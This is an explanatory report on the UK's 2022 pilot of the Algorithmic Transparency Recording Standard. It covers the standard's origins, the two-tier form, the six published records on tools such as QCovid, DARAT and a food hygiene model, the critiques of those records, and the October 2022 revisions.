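# The 2022 pilot of the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard

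## What the standard asks for and how the pilot was run

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is the UK government's standard form for publishing how a public body uses an algorithmic tool. An algorithmic tool is any software, from a statistical model to an AI system, that supports or carries out part of the body's work. Each completed form, called a record, covers one tool and appears on the government's website, GOV.UK. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which advised the government on data and AI, built the form with the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), a Cabinet Office unit that owned the standard. They released a first version in November 2021, piloted it in 2022 with teams from police forces, regulators, a council and other public bodies, and issued a revised version in January 2023. For most of that time it was called the Algorithmic Transparency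 Standard, and officials called a record a "transparency report". The form was voluntary throughout the pilot, though the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* now describes it as a requirement for certain organisations and tools.

### Where the idea came from

The CDEI's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020) started from the problem that outsiders could not easily find out which algorithms the public sector was using, or where. The available counts differed. The CDEI cited a Guardian investigation that found about 140 of 408 councils using privately developed risk-assessment tools, and a university study that found 53 of 96 local authorities using algorithms for prediction, risk assessment or help with decisions. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, an independent body that advises the Prime Minister, thought adoption was still limited.

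The review's Recommendation 16 was that government should place a mandatory duty of transparency on public bodies whose algorithms have "a significant influence on significant decisions affecting individuals". An algorithm has significant influence if its output meaningfully affects the result, for instance by scoring risk or sorting applications. A tool that only automates a routine step does not count. A decision is significant if it directly affects the life of a person or group. For tools that meet both conditions, the CDEI wanted public bodies to publish how they came to use the algorithm, what type it was, how it fitted into the wider decision, and what they had done to treat people fairly. It accepted exemptions for national security, and thought that choosing carefully which details to publish could address worries about trade secrets or people gaming the system.

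The CDEI also asked government to define the scope of the duty more precisely and to pilot it, and suggested starting in one part of the public sector, such as services that central departments run directly. It did not expect publication alone to produce trust. Following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, it proposed that interested people be able to find the information, understand it, apply it to their own concerns and check the basis of its claims.

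In September 2020, two months before the review came out, the UK government promised in its *National Data Strategy* (2020) to work with the CDEI and others "to pilot approaches to algorithmic transparency this year". The pilot did not begin until January 2022. In the meantime, the government's *Appendix A* (2021), an update on the bias review, restated Recommendation 16 and promised to develop and pilot transparency measures, but did not commit to a mandatory duty. The government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) then set the narrower task of developing a cross-government standard. It left the question of a mandatory duty to a separate consultation on data protection law, which closed ten days before the standard came out.

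The CDDO launched a voluntary form, although it grew out of a proposal for a legal duty. In its launch press release, the UK government said the form was meant to let experts and the public scrutinise government algorithms, help build public trust, make the use of algorithms more visible across the public sector, and help teams catch unintended consequences early.

### The public study and the two tiers

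The CDDO consulted specialists before it consulted the public, according to one of its officials in the Open Government Partnership's *Strengthening Algorithmic Transparency in the United Kingdom*. It asked academics and civil society groups what information they would like to see, then asked colleagues across government whether public bodies already collected that information and could publish it. The resulting shortlist therefore reflected what departments could supply as well as what experts wanted.

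The two units commissioned the research firm BritainThinks to find out the public's view. The researchers spent over five hours with participants across three weeks, building up their knowledge before asking them to design something, according to the CDEI's *Engaging with the public about algorithmic transparency in the public sector* (2021). A CDEI poll in July 2020 had found that 38% of people did not know that algorithmic systems supported decisions using personal data, so an ordinary survey would have asked many respondents about something they had never considered.

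BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021) gives the details. The firm recruited 36 people, of whom 32 finished, and aimed for a diverse group rather than a representative one. Fieldwork ran from 9 April to 7 May 2021, in 90-minute video discussions and on an online message board. Participants considered three invented uses of algorithms:

- a public employer scores video interviews to choose whom to meet in person;
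- a police force predicts from past crime data where it will need officers;
- a car park checks number plates against a register of permits and payments.

The job interviews worried people most. On a scale of one to ten, average trust in that use was 3.9. Parking bothered them least.

Participants thought that all the information about a public algorithm should be available somewhere, but doubted that they would read it unless something went wrong for them. So in the last phase they sorted the information into two tiers. The first was a short notice of what the algorithm does, why, and where to ask questions. The second held everything else, for anyone who looked for it. Some came to expect journalists, researchers and charities to read the second tier on the public's behalf, although in an earlier exercise only three of the 32 participants (9%) had chosen experts' access to detailed information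 as the most important thing.

The CDDO kept the study's two tiers but changed the distinction between them. In the study, tier one was information that an organisation would actively give people before or when they encountered an algorithm, especially if the stakes were high. Participants talked about leaflets, and some expected door-to-door notices about police algorithms. The CDDO's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard?* (2021) instead defines Tier 1 as basic information for non-experts and Tier 2 as more detailed information for specialists. Public bodies publish both on GOV.UK, where readers have to look for them. BritainThinks had warned that making information available was, on its own, "unlikely to have a substantial impact on public knowledge and trust".

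### The first version of the form

The pilot used the form in the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Standard v1.1* (2021), dated 2 December 2021. This version differs from the 29 November release only in corrected typing errors and the format of two web-address fields, according to the change log on the UK government's *Algorithmic transparency data standard* (2021) page. The form has 37 fields, four of them in Tier 1: the tool's name, a description, a web address for further information, and a contact email. Of these four, only the web address is optional.

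For the Tier 1 description, the template asked teams to explain how the tool works, how it fits into their decisions, what problem it solves and why they were justified in using it. The description alone runs to about 250 words in *Registration Inbox AI* (2022), a pilot record from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, about a tool that sorts emails.

Tier 2 has 33 fields in five groups.

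| Group | Fields | Marked as required | What a team enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner and responsibility | 7 | 3 | Organisation, team and senior owner; any outside supplier, its role and its access to data |
| Description | 8 | 4 | Purpose, benefits, alternatives, type of model, frequency of use, stage of development, maintenance, system design |
| Oversight | 5 | 2 | The tool's place in the decision, what staff see and decide, their training, routes of appeal |
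| Data | 6 | 5 | Datasets, their contents and origin, sharing agreements, access and storage |
| Risks and impact assessments | 7 | 2 | Assessments made, with dates and links; risks and what the team did about them |

The instructions are brief. Under "scope", a team must state both the tool's intended purpose and "what it's not been designed for", and can list uses that people might wrongly assume it has. Under "alternatives considered", the team lists any non-algorithmic options it looked at, or describes how staff made the decision before. The regulator answered this in one sentence, saying that people used to read and answer the emails by hand. Under "appeals and review", the team describes "the mechanisms that are in place for review or appeal of the decision".

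The form marks 16 of the 33 Tier 2 fields as required and two as optional, and leaves the status of the other 15 blank. Oddly, a team had to name the tool's risks, but the field for how it had reduced them is unmarked. The field for the tool's influence over the decision is also unmarked, although that influence was central to Recommendation 16. The missing markings may have mattered little in a supported pilot (the regulator's team put something in every row, if sometimes only "n/a"), but they would matter more to a team working alone.

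The first version also has no fields for two things the CDEI's review had wanted public bodies to disclose, the known limitations of their data and the steps they took to monitor fairness. A team would have had to raise these under risks or impact assessments. The first version has no field for the tool's accuracy either, but the October 2022 revision added one.

The CDDO set a wider initial scope than the review had. It prioritised tools that deal directly with the public, such as chatbots, and tools that meet certain technical criteria, influence decisions and could affect the public. This meant a chatbot could qualify even if it didn't influence decisions about people.

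### The pilot

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 November 2021 | The CDDO publishes the first version |
| January 2022 | The CDDO and CDEI begin work with pilot teams |
| 1 June 2022 | They publish the first two records, with preliminary findings |
| 6 July 2022 | The Information Commissioner's Office record appears |
| 10 October 2022 | They put a revised draft on GitHub, a public site for sharing code and documents, and thank nine teams |
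| January 2023 | The government publishes the revised version on GOV.UK |

The pilot's end date is less clear than its start date. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, a case study that the UK government supplied to the OECD's innovation observatory, gives the end date as June 2022 in one place and August in another.

The CDEI's *Piloting the UK algorithmic transparency standard* (2022) lists five steps that each team went through. The team first attended an introductory session, then a workshop where it worked through the template in detail and considered how the template applied to its tool. It then wrote a first draft with help from the CDDO and CDEI. The fourth step was an evaluation workshop about the experience of filling in the form, and the fifth was publication on GOV.UK.

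Because of that order, teams gave feedback before their own record had any readers, so the workshops could cover what writing a record was like but not how readers responded to it. None of the five steps involved showing a finished record to a member of the public, a journalist or someone affected by the tool. The government's case study for the OECD mentions user testing with the public only as a plan for the following months.

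The two units also sought views on the form itself through an open call for public comments and discussions with officials in other departments. They held two roundtables for companies that sell algorithmic tools to government, one hosted by the trade association techUK and the other by the Crown Commercial Service, the government's central purchasing body. About 100 supplier representatives attended. Separately, a group of academics accompanied the police pilots and interviewed people in policing. Oswald, Chambers and colleagues (2022) published this work as *The UK Algorithmic Transparency Standard*.

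Participation was voluntary, and each team chose which tool to bring. This affects how the results can be read, because a team with an awkward or contested tool could stay away or bring a different one. The government recognised a version of this problem in its case study, where it listed too few "high impact" uses in the pilot as a potential failure and proposed talking to a broader range of teams.

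In the CDEI's *Developing the Algorithmic Transparency Standard in the open* (2022), the two units thanked nine teams by name. Six of them produced the published records:

- the Food Standards Agency;
- the Data Products team at the Government Digital Service, formerly GOV.UK Data Labs;
- Hampshire and Thames Valley Police;
- a joint team from NHS Digital and the Department of Health and Social Care;
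- the technology team at the Information Commissioner's Office;
- the Data Analytics Lab at West Midlands Police.

The other three were Bristol City Council, The National Archives and the Chief Data Office of Police Scotland. The case study for the OECD gives a higher number of pilot teams, "more than 10", but doesn't name them. The share that reached publication was two thirds if nine is the right count, and lower if the OECD case study is correct.

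Neither the CDEI's post nor the case study explains why three named teams have no record among the six. The post credits all nine with extensive feedback, so the three may well have completed much of the form without publishing it. Police Scotland, one of the three, was still missing on 24 September 2024, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology sent its *Response* to a Freedom of Information request. The *Response* lists only two police submissions to the standard, one from Hampshire and Thames Valley and one from West Midlands.

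## The six records that were published

The CDDO and CDEI published the six records in pairs. The records for QCovid, a COVID-19 risk model, and Related Links, which suggests further pages to GOV.UK readers, came out on 1 June 2022. Those for the Information Commissioner's email sorter and a food hygiene model followed on 6 July. The two police records appeared on 14 October, four days after the revised draft of the form. In February 2024 the government republished at least four of the records in a new page layout, but did not update the teams' 2022 accounts of their tools' progress.

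### QCovid

QCovid estimates how likely a person is to go into hospital with COVID-19 or die of it. The University of Oxford developed it after England's Chief Medical Officer commissioned a predictive model. The Department for Health and Social Care and NHS Digital's record, *QCovid algorithm* (2022), covers two uses. In February 2021 an early version helped add patients to the Shielded Patient List, the register of people the government advised to stay at home and avoid contact with others. Those patients also got priority for vaccination. In the later use, a clinician enters one patient's details into a tool and discusses the result with the patient.

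The method is a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard technique in medical statistics. It assumes that each characteristic multiplies a person's underlying rate of harm by a fixed factor:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline rate at time t, the x's are the person's characteristics, and the b's are weights that researchers estimate from past cases. The Oxford team used a database of 12 million patients, linked to hospital, vaccination, cancer and death data. The characteristics include age, ethnicity, deprivation, obesity, homelessness and a range of illnesses. Before QCovid, officials put people on the shielding list if they had any of a set of medical conditions, without considering demographic factors or how conditions combine.

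In the record's sample result, the patient's risk of dying after a positive test is 0.0102%, or about 10 in 100,000. The relative risk is 1.1, meaning the patient is 1.1 times as likely to die as someone of the same age and sex with none of their other risk factors. The two bodies warned that the absolute figures came from a study period before newer variants, so the tool served mainly as a guide to relative risk.

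They wrote much less about the shielding list, although that use probably affected patients more. They reported 2,180 completed assessments with the clinical tool in the first three months of 2022, but not how many people the model had added to the list, or what level of risk put someone on it. Under appeals, they wrote that patients would go over their results with a clinician. This answer fits the clinical tool, but it describes no way to appeal for someone the model had wrongly put on the list or left off it. An extract from the safety log describes one such error, in which out-of-date or missing medical records push the wrong person over the threshold. The only impact assessment in the record is a clinical safety one, even though the model uses ethnicity as an input.

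The republished *QCovid algorithm*, dated 21 February 2024, still puts the tool in "Production/run and maintain" and repeats the usage figure from early 2022.

### Related Links

Many GOV.UK pages have a box suggesting up to five other pages. Editors used to choose these by hand, and most pages had none. GOV.UK Data Labs' *Related Links* (2022) describes the tool that began selecting them in May 2019.

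Every three weeks the tool builds a map of the site in which each page is a point. It joins two pages if at least five users moved between them in the previous three weeks, or if one links to the other. An algorithm called node2vec takes many random walks through this map and gives each page a list of numbers, so that pages which often appear near each other on the walks get similar lists. The tool compares the lists by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely they point in the same direction, and publishes the five closest matches without anyone approving them first. Every reader sees the same links.

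The team clearly explained the steps before and after node2vec, but for the algorithm itself it told readers that "there are plenty of blogs online". Although the team had already published the code, it wrote in Government Digital Service's *Opening up our code and logic for algorithmic decision-making* (2022) that some details of the data and the model's assumptions had still been missing or inaccessible to readers without technical knowledge. The record therefore added some explanation to a tool that was already unusually open.

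The only risk listed in the record is that the tool suggests a wrong, useless or insensitive page. The team gives an air accident report as an example, and keeps a list of such pages that the tool may not recommend. Editors can also change links by hand, which they do two or three times a month.

Some of the record's figures are inconsistent. According to *Related Links*, about 2,000 of 600,000 pages had links before the tool, and 98% had none. But 2,000 is about 0.3% of 600,000, which would leave more than 99% without links. An earlier Government Digital Service post, *When worlds collide* (2019), put the number of pages with links at 8,000, or around 2%. The record also gives a click rate of about 5% of visits to a content page, while the team's blog post a month later gave 2% to 3% of visits to a GOV.UK page. The two rates come from different months and may count different kinds of visit.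 These discrepancies are harmless, but they suggest that nobody checked the figures closely against the team's other publications.

The stage of use in the record is also out of date. It lists the tool as in production, but *Related Navigation*, a page in GOV.UK's design guide, describes the algorithm as "currently broken".

### The Information Commissioner's email sorter

Organisations that handle personal data must usually pay a fee to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and they email its registration inbox with questions. The ICO's tool identifies only requests to change a business address. When it classifies an email as one with at least 80% confidence, it replies with a link to an online form. Other senders get a standard acknowledgement. The tool has run since 19 May 2021 and handles about 23,000 emails a month, with no manual step.

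The tool uses a Naïve Bayes classifier, one of the oldest methods for sorting text. The classifier learns from past emails how often each word appears in each type of message. It then multiplies those probabilities as though the words were independent. This assumption is false, but the method often sorts messages well anyway. Microsoft and the software company ICS.AI developed the tool.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) gave the threshold and the volume but no error rate. The error rate cannot be inferred from the 80% threshold, because a classifier's certainty scores can be too high or too low. The ICO wrote that, as a safeguard, a wrongly classified email would get the acknowledgement, but this is true only when the tool misses an address change. If the tool wrongly scores some other question above 80%, the sender gets the address form instead. The harm is small, since the tool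 never changes anyone's details, and the ICO reviews it monthly for types of request it may be missing.

The second risk in the record, which is more awkward for a data protection regulator, is failing to tell people before training began that the ICO would use their emails to train a model. The ICO responded that it had updated its privacy notice, but did not say whether it had done so before the training started.

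### The food inspection model

Councils inspect restaurants, shops and other food businesses and rate their hygiene from 0 to 5. During the pandemic they moved inspectors to COVID-19 work while new businesses kept registering, and the queue for first inspections grew. The Food Standards Agency (FSA), which runs the rating scheme with the councils, hired the technology company Cognizant to build a model that would help councils decide which businesses to inspect first.

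The model predicts a rating for a business that nobody has inspected, and the probability that the business will comply with hygiene rules (a rating of 3 or more). It uses LightGBM, software that builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones. Council officers see the predictions in a table or on a map. The FSA told them never to use the predictions alone or in place of an inspection.

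The Food Standards Agency's *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme* (2022) gives the number of data descriptors as about 120. The FSA wrote that it could not detail them all and instead gave seven broad groups, such as "Demographics of Area" and "Business Category and Type". *Algorithm to suggest food inspections abandoned* describes the model's code and an outline of its variables, both later obtained through a freedom of information request. The census data covered residents' country of birth, passport and language, as well as house prices, life expectancy and disability. Data from a commercial database apparently indicated whether an outlet was Chinese, Asian, Middle Eastern or Indian.

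The FSA's record left out two variables, country of birth and cuisine, that can stand in for the ethnicity of a business's owners. A careful reader might have guessed at country of birth from the word "demographics". Cuisine was much harder to guess, because the FSA marked "Business Category and Type" as its own internal data, while the cuisine labels came from outside. The FSA did list model bias as a risk, and gave the example of a model that consistently scores "establishments of a certain type much lower", but without the two variables readers could not judge how the model might be biased.

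The FSA's answer on appeals has a similar gap. It wrote that owners could use the existing appeal against a rating, because the tool should not affect how an inspector assesses a business. But it also listed the risk that inspectors might be swayed by seeing a predicted rating first. Owners had no way to challenge the prediction or their resulting place in the queue.

Fifteen councils tried the tool for six weeks in 2022, in a trial that cost £100,000, and the FSA then dropped it. According to the article on the information requests, the agency had "ethical concerns" that data on demographics and type of food could lead to bias against certain businesses. Many councils had also found their own ways through the backlog. The FSA's June 2023 case study, *Developing an AI-based Proof of Concept that prioritises businesses*, attributes the decision to "multiple reasons and competing priorities",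 which is compatible with the first account but wouldn't tell a restaurant owner what had been wrong. It presents the project as an example of responsible AI and describes checks for "economic bias", without mentioning cuisine or country of birth.

In June 2026, the online copy of *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme* still described the trial as "currently planned" for April 2022, in an entry on frequency of use written that February. The maintenance entry, written in June 2022, describes the trial as already under way. Both entries were in the original record, so the first was out of date when the record was published. The FSA promised to update both after the trial. The record also names only Cognizant as supplier, although Kainos and Faculty took over the next phase, according to Government Transformation's *How AI can help local authorities prioritise food inspections*.

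At least one outside reader misunderstood the tool's status. The British Frozen Food Federation's *Government publish detail on FHRS artificial intelligence tool* described it to the trade body's members as a tool "to be used" for the rating scheme, although the trial had already finished. The notice must date from February 2023 or later, because it credits the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government created that month.

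### DARAT

Police officers in England and Wales who attend a domestic abuse incident have to grade the risk of further harm. Many forces use DASH, a checklist of 27 questions about domestic abuse, stalking and honour-based violence. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police's *DARAT* describes the Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment Tool, a model the two forces were developing to work alongside DASH. Neither force was using the model for decisions when the record came out.

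DARAT is a random forest, which means that it trains many decision trees on different samples of the data and combines their votes. It sorts each incident into one of three grades according to what it expects over the following year:

- standard risk, if it expects no domestic offending;
- medium risk, if it expects offending of a less serious kind;
- high risk, if it expects an offence that causes, or risks, serious physical or mental harm or death.

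The forces took incidents from March 2017 to March 2020 and checked police records to see what happened next. The model's inputs include earlier incidents, offences, warnings and missing-person reports. The developers left out personal characteristics and planned to use them only to test the model for bias.

The developers applied DARAT's definitions to DASH and found that it had classified 46.83% of cases correctly. Their first model did 20 percentage points better, which makes about 67%, and was "nearly three times as sensitive to high harm outcomes". These are the only figures in the six records on how well a tool predicts, and they are useful but limited. DASH was not designed to predict these outcomes, as the developers acknowledged, but DARAT was. The outcomes include only crimes reported to the police. And if officers graded a case as high risk and then successfully protected the victim,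 the comparison would score DASH as wrong. The developers listed this last problem among their risks, but thought that police action had probably made little difference.

The forces did not give a starting figure for sensitivity, so their claim about it is hard to use. If DASH caught one in ten of the high-harm cases, for example, DARAT would catch about three in ten. The forces also did not report how often DARAT graded a case as high risk when no serious harm followed.

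Other evidence on DASH is more favourable. *Study puts spotlight on assessment tool used to predict deadly domestic abuse* (Symonds, 2025) reports that researchers at Swansea and Cardiff universities examined 1,000 cases from the Dyfed-Powys force and found that DASH works but could be improved. CEP's *Domestic abuse* (2025), a policy brief from the London School of Economics, recommends screening cases first with machine learning on criminal histories, which is closer to the thinking behind DARAT. However, the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, does not believe that existing models can yet replace the interview in which officers first identify risk, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council's *Police use of domestic abuse risk assessment tools*.

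Hampshire and Thames Valley Police listed 46 risks, far more than any other team, and described a response to each. The developers wrote that they had not worked out how to retrain the model once police action began to change the outcomes it learns from, and that they would have to solve this before any live use. They also planned to withhold details that might let someone manipulate the score.

Much of the oversight section describes plans. The forces had not yet designed the training, the officers' screen or any route of appeal, and were leaving the equality assessment until the model was finished. They expected to require stronger evidence from officers to lower DARAT's grade than to raise it. This would guard against missing victims, but it would also make high grades harder to overrule, which could matter a good deal to a suspect.

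### The West Midlands analysis

West Midlands Police's *Exploratory analysis of sexual convictions* (2022) covers a finished piece of research. The number of rape and serious sexual offence investigations by the force had risen sharply over five years while its success rate fell. Its analysts wanted to know which factors, such as the number of officers on a case, affected the chance of a charge. They gave their findings to the investigating department in February 2020, more than two and a half years before the record appeared.

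The analysts ran four methods to see whether their findings agreed. Two were forms of logistic regression, which estimates how each factor shifts the odds of an outcome while holding the others constant. The third was a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of which factors influence which. The fourth, a gradient boosting machine, only ranked the factors by importance. The force reported that the findings agreed, and that it could improve successful outcomes by "circa 30%" without more officers. It did not explain in the record how it reached that figure, or whether it meant 30 percentage points or 30% more successes.

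The force wrote that bias "is not applicable in this instance" because the model explained past cases and did not predict new ones, and because it used people's characteristics as controls. The variables in the record include the sex of victims, and the age and ethnic appearance of both victims and suspects.

The reason has some merit, because the analysis gave no score to any victim or suspect, and including ethnicity as a control can stop its effect from showing up as the effect of something else. But bias can also enter through the data, for example if officers investigated some victims' reports less thoroughly or recorded ethnic appearance inconsistently. A model that explains past cases will reproduce those patterns in its findings, which the force used when it considered how to allocate investigators. Age was also more than a control. Under benefits, the force reported that success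 rates differed between victims with different characteristics, "predominantly age", and that the department had looked into this further. The force did not say in the record what the analysis had found about ethnicity, but it pointed readers to the full report in the files of a January 2020 meeting.

The force gave no contact address and no senior owner, so a reader with questions about any of this had nobody named to ask.

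### Stage of use and effect on individuals

| Tool | Stage when the record appeared | Effect on individuals |
|---|---|---|
| QCovid | Clinical tool in use; shielding list closed | Advice to shield and earlier vaccination in 2021; later, advice from a clinician |
| Related Links | In use since May 2019 | The same suggested pages for every reader |
| ICO email sorter | In use since May 2021 | Which automatic reply a sender gets |
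| Food inspection model | Council trial under way or just over | How soon an inspector visits a business |
| DARAT | In development | None yet; if adopted, police protection for victims and action against suspects |
| West Midlands analysis | Finished in February 2020 | Indirect, through how the force allocates investigators |

Three of the tools were in routine use, and two of those could do little more harm than wasting a person's time. The tools that dealt with serious matters were mostly not in routine use. DARAT had not yet influenced a decision, and the West Midlands analysis no longer did. The CDEI's 2020 review recommended transparency where algorithms have a significant influence on significant decisions. QCovid's role in the shielding list comes closest to that description, but the list had closed before the record was published. The clinical version of QCovid is a borderline case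 because it informs a conversation about a patient's health but leaves the decision to the patient and clinician.

The stage of use also affected what the teams could write. Teams with live tools could report how much people used them, but two of the three named only one or two risks, and none gave an error rate. The DARAT team, whose tool had no users, wrote the longest account of what might go wrong.

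## What the evaluation found and how the form was changed

The CDDO and CDEI reported what they had learned from the pilot in two blog posts. The CDEI published the first on 1 June 2022, when four of the six records had yet to appear and the evaluation was still under way. In it, the CDEI promised a further post with more detail on the findings and how the two units had used them. In the October post, officials listed and explained the main changes to the form but added little about what the teams had told them. The two units do not appear to have published a fuller evaluation.

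### What the pilot teams reported

The teams generally supported algorithmic transparency but were aware of its risks, though officials did not say in the June post what those risks were. The teams thought the form was useful for informing people interested in a tool. The QCovid team, for example, expected that documenting the process could help explain to patients how and why clinicians made their recommendations. Teams also told officials that filling in the form could prompt useful questions inside their organisations.

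Their complaints were mostly practical. They wanted the template to be easier to use and found parts of it too vague. They needed to know how much detail to give, who in an organisation should complete the form, and when in a tool's life to do so.

These findings come mainly from workshops with teams that had volunteered. Officials did not say how many of the nine teams made each point or whether anyone disagreed. The QCovid team's remark is only a prediction about patients, and officials did not report asking any patients.

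The Related Links team gave a fuller account in the Government Digital Service's July 2022 post. Completing the template had made the developers reflect on their approach, clarify their assumptions and spell out how the tool reaches its suggestions. They expected the record to help colleagues who took over the tool, and recommended the template to every public sector team that uses algorithms. They did not mention changing the tool as a result. The improvements they described, such as stopping it from running out of memory, had other causes.

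Two CDEI officials, Aston and Durkee, later reported a similar benefit in *The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), writing that the form encouraged different parts of an organisation to work together and to consider ethical questions from several perspectives. The benefit to the teams is probably the pilot's best-supported finding, because the people who reported it were in a position to know. They were much less able to judge whether a record would help anyone outside.

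### The police interviews

The academics who accompanied the police pilots interviewed a wider group, not all of whom had filled in the form. They spoke to 16 people online in February and March 2022, ten from police organisations and six from the commercial sector, including consultants. Oswald and colleagues first reported the results in 2022. The peer-reviewed paper *Exploring Police Perspectives on Algorithmic Transparency* (Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues, 2023) also reported them.

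The researchers warned that people who volunteer for such a study may favour transparency more than the police in general do, and that chief officers might hold different views. They also had to fit the pilot's timetable, so they could not rule out that more interviews would have added something new. One of the researchers, Marion Oswald, sat on the CDEI's advisory board, so the study was not wholly independent of the government.

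Most interviewees saw some benefit in the form. Several linked the form to public trust, which matters particularly to British police because they claim to police by consent. Others hoped forces could use the published records to see what other forces had tried and avoid paying for the same failures. One police interviewee found it useful to imagine the worst a tool could do. A commercial interviewee thought tools would improve only if experts also reviewed the records.

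Their fears were more varied:

- A force might publish enough to alarm people but not enough to reassure them. One officer worried that an accuracy rate of 60% would sound poor to anyone who did not know what was normal for such a tool.
- Criminals might exploit published details. A tool that predicts whether police can solve a crime may use only a few kinds of evidence, which an offender could take care not to leave.
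- If forces had to disclose every tool, the list might also reveal which capabilities they lacked.
- Records might lead to more freedom of information requests, though another officer regarded these as a normal part of the job.

The interviewee who described how an offender might exploit a tool did not expect this in domestic abuse cases, where emotions usually run too high for that kind of planning. This is some reason to doubt that the DARAT developers needed to withhold details for fear of manipulation, although it is only one person's opinion.

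The same interviewee objected that public scrutiny may miss a badly built tool with a dull purpose, because people will comment on the uses that sound worrying. The pilot records would have done little to prevent this, since they gave no error rate for any of the three tools in routine use.

All the interviewees agreed that the scope was unclear. One police interviewee had struggled to decide when a spreadsheet macro needed disclosing. To show the problem, the researchers turned the pilot's scope rules into a points test and applied it to common police tools. A tool qualified as a priority if it dealt directly with the public, or if it met at least one condition in each of three groups: its technical method, its effect on the public and its part in a decision. A map that predicts where crime will happen would probably qualify, but a map of past crimes would not. A risk score for an individual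 would qualify if it came from machine learning, but might not if it came from simple rules. The technical conditions depended on the word "complex", which the CDDO had not defined, so a force could often decide for itself whether a tool qualified.

Interviewees disagreed about when to publish. One police interviewee liked the idea of submitting a light version early, because feedback could save a lot of work. Others did not want to disclose experiments that might never lead to a working tool. The researchers proposed that the government consider a "Standard-Lite" for early projects. They also recommended starting with a defined list of tools, adding a glossary, creating a non-public version of the form for sensitive tools, and using contracts that oblige suppliers to help. They found no overriding reason to leave the police out of the Standard.

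One officer suggested that the government should eventually compare the effort forces put into the form with how much the public used it, in case it had become "a bit of a white elephant". The pilot included no such comparison.

### A legal charity's objections

Public Law Project, a charity that uses research and legal casework to improve public decisions, sent *Algorithmic Transparency Standard Pilot* (2022) to the CDDO on 28 February. No records existed yet, so the charity's lawyers assessed the form itself. They asked whether a record would help someone understand and challenge a decision, or prepare for one, as visa and benefit applicants can now do by reading the published policy.

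They concluded that neither tier required enough detail for this. Teams did not have to give the rules or criteria that a simple tool applied. A team could perhaps satisfy the system architecture field with a picture of the files in a private code repository. The charity wanted Tier 1 to include the criteria and Tier 2 to include enough detail for an affected person to understand the whole process, possibly with a working copy of the tool that people could test.

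The charity also objected to the technical conditions in the scope rules. It argued that if a tool helps to decide someone's rights, the person needs an explanation whether or not the method is complex. The police researchers' example of a rule-based risk score supports this, because a simple score can affect a suspect as much as a sophisticated one.

The charity mainly wanted a law to make the form compulsory. In its experience, departments were generally unwilling to share information about their algorithms, so it thought a voluntary form would miss the most important cases. It feared that departments might use a published record as an excuse to refuse freedom of information requests. It wanted bodies to update their records regularly, perhaps every six months, and to keep publishing data on how well their tools worked and whom they affected. It also asked the government to evaluate the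 pilot and publish the results.

### An academic reading of the first four records

Sanchez-Graells, a legal academic who studies public procurement, tested the records themselves in *Algorithmic transparency* (2022). He read the four published by July. For each tool, he imagined how it might cause harm, then checked whether the record showed that the public body had dealt with that risk, or at least gave readers enough information to challenge the body about it.

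He found the food inspection record useful because the Food Standards Agency had listed risks close to the ones he had thought of. The QCovid record was harder to use, partly because it covered two very different uses of the model, which he thought should have separate records, and partly because a reader needed medical as well as technical knowledge. From the Information Commissioner's record, he could not tell what happened to an email after the tool had answered it, or whom to contact about the tool.

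The Related Links record led him to ask why editors rarely changed the links by hand. The suggestions could have been good, or nobody may have had time to check them. A comment under the Government Digital Service's post suggests a third possibility, that people who noticed bad links couldn't change them. A reader whose team managed some pages had found unrelated links on them, but the team had no access to change them. A developer replied that managing editors could send in a request. One comment proves little about the whole site, but it suggests that the number of edits is a poor measure of quality.

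An expert reading a record this way can notice a weak answer but has little chance of noticing a missing variable, as the food inspection record shows. Sanchez-Graells had considered the risk that the model might profile certain businesses and their owners, and he still judged the record useful. He could not have known that the agency had left out country of birth and type of cuisine.

He also predicted that the quality of records would fall as their number grew and the two units withdrew their help.

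### What changed in October 2022

Officials wrote that they had considered the impact and feasibility of each piece of feedback. They published the result on GitHub as *Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2022). The table lists the five changes the CDEI described in its October post alongside related points from outside critics. Officials credited the pilot and consultation in general, so a match does not prove that a particular critic caused a change.

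| Change | Reason officials gave | Related outside criticism |
|---|---|---|
| New fields for publication, update and archive dates, and for the version of the form | Readers need to know the context of a record | Sanchez-Graells wanted dates and version numbers on successive versions of a record |
| Optional detailed description | Pilot teams wanted to explain the tool as one consistent story | Public Law Project wanted the tool's rules and criteria |
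| Model performance | Teams can set out the measures they use | Police interviewees wanted help with presenting accuracy |
| Data cleaning, completeness and representativeness | Teams should reflect openly on the quality of their data | Zilka and colleagues list these fields among the changes related to their study |
| Technical and data sections merged | The two overlap, and teams usually consider them together | None |

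The draft has 49 fields, compared with 37 in the UK government's first version. Nine of the additional fields are for dates, titles and similar details, and one is an annex. Tier 2 grew by only two fields, because officials combined seven fields on risks and impact assessments into two. They also decided which fields were compulsory and marked every field accordingly. In Tier 2, 22 of the 35 fields are compulsory, up from 16 in the first version.

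Some of the most useful changes were in these markings and in the instructions, though officials did not highlight them in the October post. A team now had to explain how much the tool influences a decision, name a senior owner (which West Midlands Police had not done) and describe how it had reduced the risks it listed.

The new instructions on data address almost exactly the problem in the food inspection record. A team that cannot list every variable must at least disclose the ones with the most predictive power, any protected characteristics, and any "potential proxies" for them. A protected characteristic is one, such as race or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination, and a proxy is a variable that can stand in for one. Under this rule, the Food Standards Agency should have disclosed country of birth and cuisine. Readers would still have had to trust the agency to do so,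 because the form includes no check on what a team leaves out.

The performance field fills the largest technical gap in the pilot records. The instructions suggest reporting precision (the share of a tool's positive results that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases that it finds), and teams must also report any bias they have identified. But teams do not have to compare the tool with the method it replaced or with any benchmark, so the field does not resolve the officer's worry about the 60% figure. In the DARAT record, the comparison with DASH gave readers a way to interpret the accuracy figure.

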